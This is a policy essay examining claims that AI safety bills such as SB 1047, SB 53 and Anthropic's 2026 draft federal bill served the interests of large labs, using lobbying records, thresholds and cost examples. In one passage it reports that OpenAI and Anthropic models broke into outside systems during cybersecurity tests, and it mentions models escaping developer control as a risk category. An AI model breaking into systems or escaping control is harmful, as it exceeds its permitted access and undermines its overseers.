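Heritage also alleged that "the hidden hand of Big Tech" was behind many of the more than 400 AI bills then before state legislatures, working through trade associations and "lavishly funded nonprofits". It named no company that had asked for SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. The sponsors were nonprofits: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic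 Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with harm from AI. If they were acting for large AI companies, those companies should have supported the bill too.

### What the theory predicts

Heritage said SB 1047 would cripple small developers, while large ones would have their lawyers handle the paperwork. If that was right, Salop and Scheffman's reasoning about rivals' costs implies that OpenAI, Google and the other leading labs should have supported the bill, and startups and their investors should have opposed it.

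Judging by the bill's text, however, the large labs should have opposed it and most startups should have been indifferent. The labs would have had to pay for audits and tests, while startups below the threshold would have had no new duties and so no added compliance costs.

If the bill had deterred Meta from publishing its best open-weight models, labs that sell access to closed models would have lost a free competitor, and startups that build on Meta's models would have lost a cheap supplier. OpenAI and Google therefore had a reason to support the bill even though it exempted startups, while Meta and many startups had a reason to oppose it. This means opposition from startups is consistent with more than one explanation. The closed labs' positions are more informative, because both versions of the capture theory predict that those labs would support the bill.

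### Who supported and opposed the bill

The positions below come mostly from the parties' own letters, including letters from OpenAI (2024), Anthropic (2024) and Andreessen Horowitz (2024). The positions of Google, Meta and Microsoft come from The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), which quotes letters from Google and Meta and mentions one from Microsoft. The startup incubator Y Combinator's position comes from Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill, quotes Elon Musk's statement in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*.

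| Party | Position | Date in 2024 | What the accusation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | August 21 | Support |
| Google | Opposed | By August 12 | Support |
| Microsoft | Among the opponents, according to The Markup | By August 12 | Support |
| Meta | Opposed | June | Support as an incumbent, opposition as an open-weight developer |
| Anthropic, before the August amendments | Would support the bill if amended | Several weeks before August 21 | Support |
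| Anthropic, after them | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but no endorsement | August 21 | Support |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | California "should probably pass" it | August 26 | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | By July 1, and in a letter of August 2 | Opposition |
| Y Combinator, with about 140 startups | Opposed | June | Opposition |
| The three sponsoring nonprofits | Supported | By June 18 | Support |

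The prediction was wrong about OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It was right about the investors and the sponsors, but almost any theory would have predicted their positions. The first of the four questions is whether the accused asked for the rule, and the biggest companies asked lawmakers to reject this one. OpenAI, the supposed beneficiary, was lobbying on the same side as its accusers. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

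Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener made two claims that seem to conflict. The firm argued that the cost of lawyers would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech". It also said the bill had drawn objections from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, called this "the most bipartisan, broad opposition I've ever seen", as ThePrint reported. If the bill would have benefited large developers, it is strange that they were so united in opposing it.

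Anthropic fits the accusation better than the others, though not very well. It told Newsom that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" and largely exempt smaller ones. It already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, as did Google and OpenAI, and it wanted companies without one to adopt one. That could have been an attempt to raise competitors' costs, but those competitors were other frontier developers, several of them far richer than Anthropic. Anthropic had also spent the summer asking for a weaker bill, without the Frontier Model Division and with less power for the state to act before any harm occurred. It said it was "not certain" the benefits outweighed the costs. Critics found more support for the accusation in its later lobbying.

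Musk's support is harder to explain as commercial self-interest, because his company xAI was training large models and would probably have had to comply. Bindu Reddy, the Abacus AI chief executive who had praised Vance's hearing remarks, thought the bill would hurt xAI and asked why Musk supported it. Casado joked that Musk had moved out of California and then backed a law to damage the state, but Mowshowitz points out that xAI was still there. Musk said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. Andreessen Horowitz was fighting the bill even though it had invested in xAI that May.

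The bill's supporters included people who had worked inside the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that year and accused it of "recklessly racing" towards advanced AI, told CalMatters in an article carried by The Markup that he supported the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, also endorsed it. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had once worked for Google, opposed it. Scientists did not split along the line between companies and everyone else, but their split does not support the idea that concern about catastrophe served OpenAI.

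Hostility to large technology companies could also lead a Republican to vote for the bill. "It's time that Big Tech plays by some kind of a rule," said Devon Mathis, a Republican in the state Assembly, according to ABC News. He worried that power grids and water systems could fail. Heritage also distrusted the companies but reached the opposite conclusion about the bill.

### Opposing one rule while wanting another

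A large AI company could oppose SB 1047 and still want regulation that protects it from competitors. The bill would have exposed large labs to audits, penalties and whistleblowers without creating a barrier to entry, so a company seeking protection might well have preferred a federal licensing agency. Altman had asked for one in 2023. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) described licensing as an overly invasive approach that Altman had recommended and the bill had avoided. Microsoft's president had also praised a federal licensing plan before his company joined the bill's opponents.

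OpenAI's letter gives this reply some support. Its central objection was that Congress and federal agencies, not states, should regulate frontier models, because weapons and competition with China are national concerns. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law, which is unclear from the letter. If it would, then it objected only to a state imposing the bill's burdens.

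But the federal bills that OpenAI endorsed would have done little to protect it from new competitors. They were the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act, three of the bills without binding duties that Cruz's committee had approved in July.

The best evidence for the reply comes from a different California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. OpenAI supported it, according to a Reuters report that Mowshowitz quotes. He notes that OpenAI had for a year been holding back a watermarking system that it considered 99.9 percent effective, and that no competitor was known to have one as good. A watermarking mandate would have raised competitors' costs by forcing them to develop something OpenAI already had.

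Mowshowitz treats that as one of several possible motives. OpenAI may have hoped that AB 3211 would draw support away from SB 1047, or it may have thought, as it said, that labelling was a good idea in an election year. In its SB 1047 letter, OpenAI had also listed deepfakes among the subjects suitable for state law, though Mowshowitz thinks this distinction is weak because AB 3211 would in practice have applied far outside California. OpenAI's advantage under the bill is a reason to investigate its motive but doesn't prove what that motive was.

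The reply therefore supports only a narrower charge, that OpenAI may have wanted licensing in 2023 and a watermarking mandate in 2024 for commercial reasons. Each of those claims can be tested against the terms of the rule. The reply does not support Heritage's claim that SB 1047 was a gift to the companies that fought it, or the claim that safety groups work for the labs, since the groups spent months promoting a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted to defeat. Some critics had said the bill would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly, and Mowshowitz challenged them to withdraw the claim once OpenAI opposed the bill. If support for a rule counts as evidence of capture, and opposition counts as evidence that the company wanted a different rule, nothing the company does could refute the accusation.

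### Prison for developers

Investors led the public campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website and devoted a podcast to it, and Y Combinator organised the startups' letter. Fortune (2024) described a fight between AI safety experts and some of technology's top venture capitalists, which Wiener compared to the rival gangs in West Side Story. On July 1, Wiener answered both firms in writing.

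Y Combinator's letter falsely warned that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The version of the bill then before the Assembly required a company to certify its safety work under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement. A developer who made an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have committed perjury.

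Andreessen Horowitz was more careful. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, warned of jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator, which the bill roughly allowed if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In its August letter, the firm added that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about the size and likelihood of possible harms, and would protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk, which would give the regulator little useful information. This is a reasonable criticism of perjury as an enforcement tool, but it has little to do with startups.

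The August amendments removed the perjury provision, and the final bill created no new crime. Existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied. In a letter that month, the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade group, also objected to criminal liability and claimed that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards" (NVCA, 2024). Even the earlier text required only "reasonable assurance", and Andreessen Horowitz's own letter quotes the explanation that this "does not mean full certainty".

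### Duties on small startups

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely exceeded it, and cited startups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the threshold measured the cost of computing for one model, not a company's total funding. A company may spend most of its funding on several models, salaries and serving customers.

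The firm also misread the bill's compute thresholds. Its letter said that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, and that the number of covered models would probably triple within a year. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. A model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26, which none of the three had reached. The three models named were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4, so they were also poor evidence that the bill put startups at risk.

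The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". The bill defined modified copies broadly, but it put the duties on the "developer", and someone who adapted a model became a developer only by fine-tuning it above the threshold. The firm was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost in August, but the amendments two weeks later added one.

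A few startups would have had to comply with SB 1047, because a young company can spend as much as an established one on training a frontier model. To show that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, Andreessen Horowitz cited an article about OpenAI's losses. If OpenAI counts as a startup, the bill did burden startups, but it can't also have helped OpenAI at their expense.

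The firms also warned of new civil liability. Wiener replied that people harmed by a model of any size can already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, and that his bill allowed only the attorney general to sue. His reply is correct but incomplete, because SB 1047 would have added penalties and specific duties for covered models. The bill would have changed very little for a startup below the threshold.

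The better argument about small firms was indirect. Many startups build on free models, so a rule that made those models scarcer could hurt these firms even though it never applied to them.

### The end of open-weight models

Some opponents said the bill would effectively ban open-weight AI because a developer cannot shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the text did not quite limit the duty that way. The June definition applied the limit to modified versions of a model but not to the original. The final bill applied it to both.

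The AI Alliance, a group of companies and university labs, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that an earlier version of the bill seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". It objected partly to an exemption for models that were clearly not dangerous, because hardly any would have qualified. The Assembly committee then deleted the exemption. Mowshowitz thinks the opponents had misunderstood the exemption, since it could only have reduced the number of models the rules applied to.

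SB 1047 would still have been harder on developers of open-weight models than on closed labs. The safety protocol had to describe how the company tested for dangers that might appear after someone else modified the model, including by removing its safeguards. A closed lab can monitor its users and cut them off, but Meta would have had to judge the danger before publishing a model, with no way to correct a mistake afterward. It could not have published a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could have been sued if a published model materially enabled a catastrophe. A developer was not responsible, however, if its model made no material contribution to the harm.

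How much this would have mattered depends on how dangerous future models turned out to be. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model in the summer of 2024, was below the threshold, and Meta could still have published a larger successor that passed its tests. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports opponents' concern that Meta would close its models anyway to reduce its liability, leaving startups without a model if they could not afford to train their own. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in The Markup that open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

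These predictions about how Meta would react were reasonable to worry about, and they describe the most plausible way SB 1047 could have helped closed labs. OpenAI and Google would have benefited if Meta had stopped publishing its models, yet they opposed the bill.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether a company used the model in a high-risk setting or for important decisions.

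Heritage said the bill would crush small developers, whereas Newsom objected that it left them out. Both preferred rules based on how people use AI, but such rules would reach many more small companies than a $100 million threshold would. Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not argue that the bill would protect incumbents.

Newsom also disagreed with OpenAI's central objection. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems could do.

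The companies and investors nonetheless got the veto they had lobbied for, so it may be a case of corrosive capture. Proving that would require evidence that the lobbying changed Newsom's decision and that the public would have been better off with the bill. Newsom had other reasons to hesitate to sign it. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had urged him to veto it, including Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had written to Wiener on August 7. Newsom had also warned against overregulation in May, as CalMatters (2024) reported, so he may not have needed much persuading.

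In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and Wiener followed its work with a new bill, SB 53. His office said the bill would turn large developers' voluntary safety commitments into law and so "establish a level playing field" across the industry.

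## The accusation against Anthropic

The accusation of regulatory capture is hardest to reject in Anthropic's case. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 but opposed it by 2025, while Anthropic kept asking for rules, and for stricter ones as it grew. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. Anthropic earns this money from closed models, so it has a clear interest in what happens to open ones.

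### The call for rules in October 2024

On October 31, 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing the risks was "closing fast". It argued that narrow rules could reduce the danger and keep the benefits. It warned that governments that delayed might later write bad rules in a panic, which would slow progress without preventing harm.

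Anthropic mainly wanted developers to publish safety policies and follow them. This would have required little new work from the company, which had published its own policy in 2023. An incumbent might well ask for a rule it already meets, but a company trying to shut out competitors would presumably want a rule that was harder for them to meet.

Congress passed no law on frontier models in the eighteen months. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company had moved from supporting disclosure to supporting binding rules. He accepted much of the case against regulation. He wrote that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought these problems were especially serious for AI in 2023 and 2024, when the worst dangers were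 still in the future.

That is a coherent reason to ask for disclosure first and binding rules later. But Anthropic also asked for stricter rules as it became better able to afford them, so the timing fits either explanation.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at modern AI find something more like a real creature, which nobody fully understands. He was both hopeful and frightened, and he wanted the public to press AI companies, including his own, to disclose more.

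*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups.

Clark's essay is weak evidence for this, because in it he asked for neither licences nor limits on open models. But Sacks was describing a strategy, and Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 the month before. His claim about the states is harder to defend. The Heritage Foundation had counted more than 400 AI bills in state legislatures by June 2024, two months before Anthropic gave qualified approval to SB 1047.

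Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the charge to an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. California's rules do have some national effect, since a safety policy that a developer must publish there is in effect published everywhere.

Clark answered that working with startups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, including its preference for a single federal standard. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, and he also praised Microsoft, on whose board he sat, so his endorsement is weak evidence. Sacks replied that Hoffman was a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, but this had no bearing on AI rules either. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with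 Anthropic, sided with Sacks, although he had supported SB 1047 a year earlier.

Amodei published a longer reply on October 21. He complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies and said he strongly agreed with Vance that the country should maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because so many of them were its customers.

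The argument about customers applies only to startups that build products on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic does not gain when a startup trains a rival model or builds on a free one. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz were worried about both kinds of startup.

### SB 53 and its revenue threshold

SB 53 is the clearest test of the charge because Anthropic asked for the bill and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Nolan reports that no other major lab backed it.

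The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn about dangers. It does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

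Amodei slightly overstated the exemption. A company with less revenue that trained a model above the compute threshold would still have to publish basic information about it and report incidents. But very few startups train models at that scale, and those duties are light.

SB 53 is therefore poorly suited to hurting small companies. It could have raised costs for large competitors that did less safety work than Anthropic, but a company with $500 million in revenue is unlikely to lose its market because it has to write a safety framework. A more plausible commercial motive is that Anthropic was already paying for tests that its competitors could skip, and a law requiring all of them to account for their testing would reduce that disadvantage. The public may also benefit, since without such a law companies that test carefully have higher costs than those that don't.

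### The donation to Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safety rules. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group.

In 2024, people who called safety advocates a front for the labs could point only to shared funders and a few people who had changed jobs. Anthropic has since made a large payment to a group campaigning for safety rules. The money came from the company itself, whereas Greg Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future. Anthropic and part of the safety movement are now political allies.

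The alliance does not necessarily exist to protect Anthropic from competition. Alex Bores, the candidate on whom Public First spent the most, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which imposes its duties on large developers like Anthropic. The donation came after Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans had put tens of millions of dollars into the opposing campaign.

Anthropic had also repeatedly opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would hold back American companies. Having to follow different rules in every state does hurt small firms more than large ones, but most of the extra work from state laws like SB 53 and RAISE would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

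### Chinese open-weight models

The accusation is strongest on Chinese models, because there Anthropic has asked for limits that would burden its competitors and cost it almost nothing.

In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, matched the frontier labs' models, and its developer let anyone download it. On July 27 Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build such models. He did not support a blanket ban, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

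Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic as well as everyone else. It had also become easier to argue for testing without relying on predictions, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release. But the break-ins involved closed labs, so they are a better argument for testing Anthropic's models than for restricting anyone's open ones.

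Limits on chips and distillation would work differently. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying certain chips but leave Anthropic free to buy them. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a company with less money catch up with a leader. A leader that wants the government to restrict distillation is asking for protection from competitors that might catch up, even if it also has other aims.

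Sacks had attacked Anthropic on the All-In podcast a few days before Amodei's statement. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that American developers can download a Chinese model, run it on their own computers and change it without sending any data to China. The AI startups Thinking Machines and Cursor had both taken an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further. If the government labelled such models as the product of stolen intellectual property, he said, it would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He concluded that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition."

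Sacks's argument is much stronger than the usual complaint about compliance costs because he could name two American startups that stood to lose something. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both, so the argument also served investors, but that doesn't make it wrong.

Sacks also denied that distillation is theft. He said copying a company's secret parameters would be stealing software, but learning from a model's answers is different, and OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves defended training on other people's published work. He thought they should improve their own safeguards and enforce their terms of service.

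The charge of inconsistency is partly fair. But a customer who distils Claude has usually agreed not to, whereas a company that copies a web page often has no agreement with its author. Terms of service are also hard to enforce against a company in China. And a distilled model may reproduce the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise when a model learns from a newspaper.

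OpenAI also sells closed models but took a different position. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded it to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, along with Meta, Microsoft and Google. Selling closed models evidently does not force a company to seek limits on open ones. However, OpenAI had already published some open-weight models, and Axios describes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to be on both sides.

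In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based. It lost revenue as a result, which is some evidence that it believes what it says about China. But the decision doesn't address Sacks's point about American startups, which are not what Anthropic says it fears.

### Amodei's answer in August 2026

Sacks repeated the charge on All-In in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker, a guest on the show, claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied at length on X, though Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not addressed Baker's claim.

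Amodei wrote that his company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. He thought AI tended to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing. He thought open models only partly solved this, since they also need computing to train and run. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" but address their particular risks.

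SB 53 supports his claim about exemptions. It is less clear how much room he would leave for open models. As with SB 1047, open models would find it harder to pass a test that counts what strangers could do after removing a model's safeguards. That difference has a safety reason, but it would still favour Anthropic.

In reply, Sacks predicted that any AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait in line for approval while China went ahead. This is a good objection to a rule that requires an official decision before every release. It does not apply to SB 53, which lets developers release models without waiting for approval. How strongly it applies to mandatory testing depends on how long the tests take and how many models need them.

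### The draft bill of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in Anthropic's June policy framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

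In July 2024, Ted Cruz described AI companies getting their former employees into government to write the rules. In Anthropic's case, current employees wrote legislative text and took it to Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers wanted to see its framework as a bill, so his team turned it into one and shared it with a few offices. On December 7, Amodei said that some of those offices had asked for the language, but that the team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document. He had not read it himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

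Companies and advocacy groups often draft bills for Congress, so the practice does not prove regulatory capture. The contents matter more, and critics attacked them for opposite reasons.

Sacks thought the bill covered too much. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

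He is right that 10^25 operations was no longer the frontier, since several models had already passed it by August 2024. It is a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and SB 53. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, roughly the assumption in SB 1047, then 10^25 cost about $10 million, which plenty of startups can raise, and the price keeps falling.

Whether startups would have to comply depends on whether the duties apply only to companies above a certain level of revenue or spending. If the draft had SB 53's floor of $500 million in revenue, the low compute threshold would hardly matter to a startup. Without such a floor, Sacks's prediction would probably come true, and Anthropic would be seeking something quite different from the exemptions Amodei described in August. Cimino's public answer addressed four main criticisms of the draft but not the compute threshold.

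**Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill required too little.** *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would make developers hire outside evaluators to check for catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

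The draft would also make it difficult to block a dangerous model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

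The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier. It would not override child-safety or civil-rights laws. Hashim says the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

These terms fit Sacks's account badly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without a licensing system, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Such audits would be bad for safety but would do little to raise a rival's costs. The draft lacked both the strict standards and the wide agency discretion that a company should have wanted if it sought regulation as a barrier to entry.

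The draft's terms fit corrosive capture much better. Anthropic's own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had called for a regulator "with teeth" and for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. The draft dropped the standards and made it hard for the regulator to prove its case in court. It would also override state laws, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. In a comment that Hashim quotes, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to control everyone else.

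Anthropic had some reason for that fear, because the Trump administration had restricted its Fable 5 model in June without any clear procedure. A court hearing would protect every developer, including Anthropic's competitors, from similar treatment. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse the power to block a model. But in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he argues that the government has to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

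Cimino said that the company had never meant to override state law so widely and would rewrite that part. It wanted states to keep a role in, for example, setting standards for evaluators. He said the thresholds for harm came from California law and might need to be reconsidered, and that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government could never block one. Amodei also called the language on state law too broad, but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

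The reaction is strong evidence against the claim that safety advocates work for the labs. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim also names Alex Bores as a critic. Bores had accepted Anthropic's help through Public First, which supported his campaign, but he still opposed the company's bill four months later.

### The four questions

Anthropic asked for rules more persistently than any other lab and drafted one in 2026. This part of the accusation is true, and the company doesn't deny it.

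Anthropic's proposals differ in how much they burden its rivals, so the accusation has no single answer. SB 53 applies to Anthropic but to almost no small companies. Limits on chips and distillation would burden Chinese developers, and also American startups if they lost access to Chinese models, while Anthropic would benefit. The draft bill could resemble either case, depending on whether its low compute threshold came with an exemption for small firms.

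Anthropic's support for SB 53's revenue exemption is some evidence of its sincerity, because a company that wanted to crush startups would not have asked to spare them. Its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is also some evidence. Its quarrel with the Trump administration is weaker evidence than its defenders suggest, because Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology mainly over its refusal to let the military use Claude without restrictions, which had little to do with its lobbying for safety rules. Lawfare, however, recommends "healthy skepticism" about Amodei's policy views, since his company's soaring value may affect his judgement even if he doesn't intend it to. That seems right, especially for Chinese models, where the policy that addresses his fears would also serve his company's interests.

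Governments have granted few of these requests. California enacted SB 53, which Anthropic supported, but Scott Wiener wrote the bill, building on the work of Newsom's experts. The federal government mostly did the opposite of what Anthropic asked. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to China, a decision Amodei publicly condemned. A year later Anthropic's draft was still a text for discussion, and Amodei said he would personally join the lobbying in Congress and the states.

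## Whether AI safety rules favour large companies

The accusers, from Andreessen to Cruz, all claimed that safety rules cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. This is true of some rules but not others, depending mostly on whom a rule covers and whether its cost grows with company size.

### Fixed costs, exemptions and delays

A hypothetical rule that costs every AI company $2 million a year, whatever its size, would take 0.2 percent of a $1 billion annual budget but 20 percent of a $10 million one, enough to pay eight engineers $250,000 each. Salop and Scheffman's reasoning works well in a case like this, because the large company loses $2 million but may gain far more if its small competitors cut back or give up.

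If the rule exempts companies with budgets under $100 million, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $2 million, so the rule slightly favours the small company. A company just above the threshold bears the heaviest burden, at 2 percent of its budget. That might persuade a few companies to stay just below the threshold, but without the exemption the small company would have paid 20 percent of its budget.

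Waiting for permission to release a product can hurt a startup more than filing paperwork does. During a three-month wait, a startup with an annual budget of $10 million spends $2.5 million, more than the whole compliance cost in the example. The large company spends $250 million, the same share of its budget, but it can keep selling its older models. A startup with nothing else to sell may run out of money. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of licensing than of a duty to file reports, even if the forms are identical.

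The federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would probably have cost far less than $2 million. The department's estimate of the paperwork hours comes to about $67,000 a year for each company, assuming $200 an hour. The actual hours would have to be thirty times the estimate for the cost to reach $2 million.

### How falling prices widen a compute threshold

An exemption protects small companies only while they stay below its threshold. If the threshold is set in training operations, it covers cheaper models as the price of computing falls. SB 1047 in effect treated 10^26 operations as about $100 million of computing. In the table, the price starts at that figure and halves every two years, a rate assumed for illustration.

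| Years after the rule starts | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |
| 6 | $12.5 million | 8 × 10^26 |
| 8 | $6.25 million | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After eight years, the rule would cover a company that spent $6.25 million on a training run, without anyone having to vote for the change. A $2 million compliance cost would add 32 percent to the price of that run.

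How soon this happens depends on how fast the price falls. If the price halves every *h* years, a run that costs *C* today will cost *c* after *h* × log₂(*C*/*c*) years. A fall from $100 million to $10 million takes 3.3 years if the price halves every year, 6.6 years if it halves every two years, and ten years if it halves every three. The 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would start at a cost of roughly $10 million.

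A cost floor prevents this. If a rule covers only models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, the effective threshold becomes the figure in the right-hand column of the table, which rises automatically. But like the $10 billion limit that Altman suggested on All-In, a cost floor also exempts dangerous models once they are cheap enough to train. A legislator who wants both to protect small companies and to regulate models with dangerous capabilities can't fully do so with one number.

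Regular revision is more flexible, because an agency can raise the threshold if models at the old level turn out to be harmless and keep it if they don't. But the agency has to revise it on time, and every revision gives companies another chance to lobby. Startups also have to plan around a threshold that may change.

### Evidence from European data protection law

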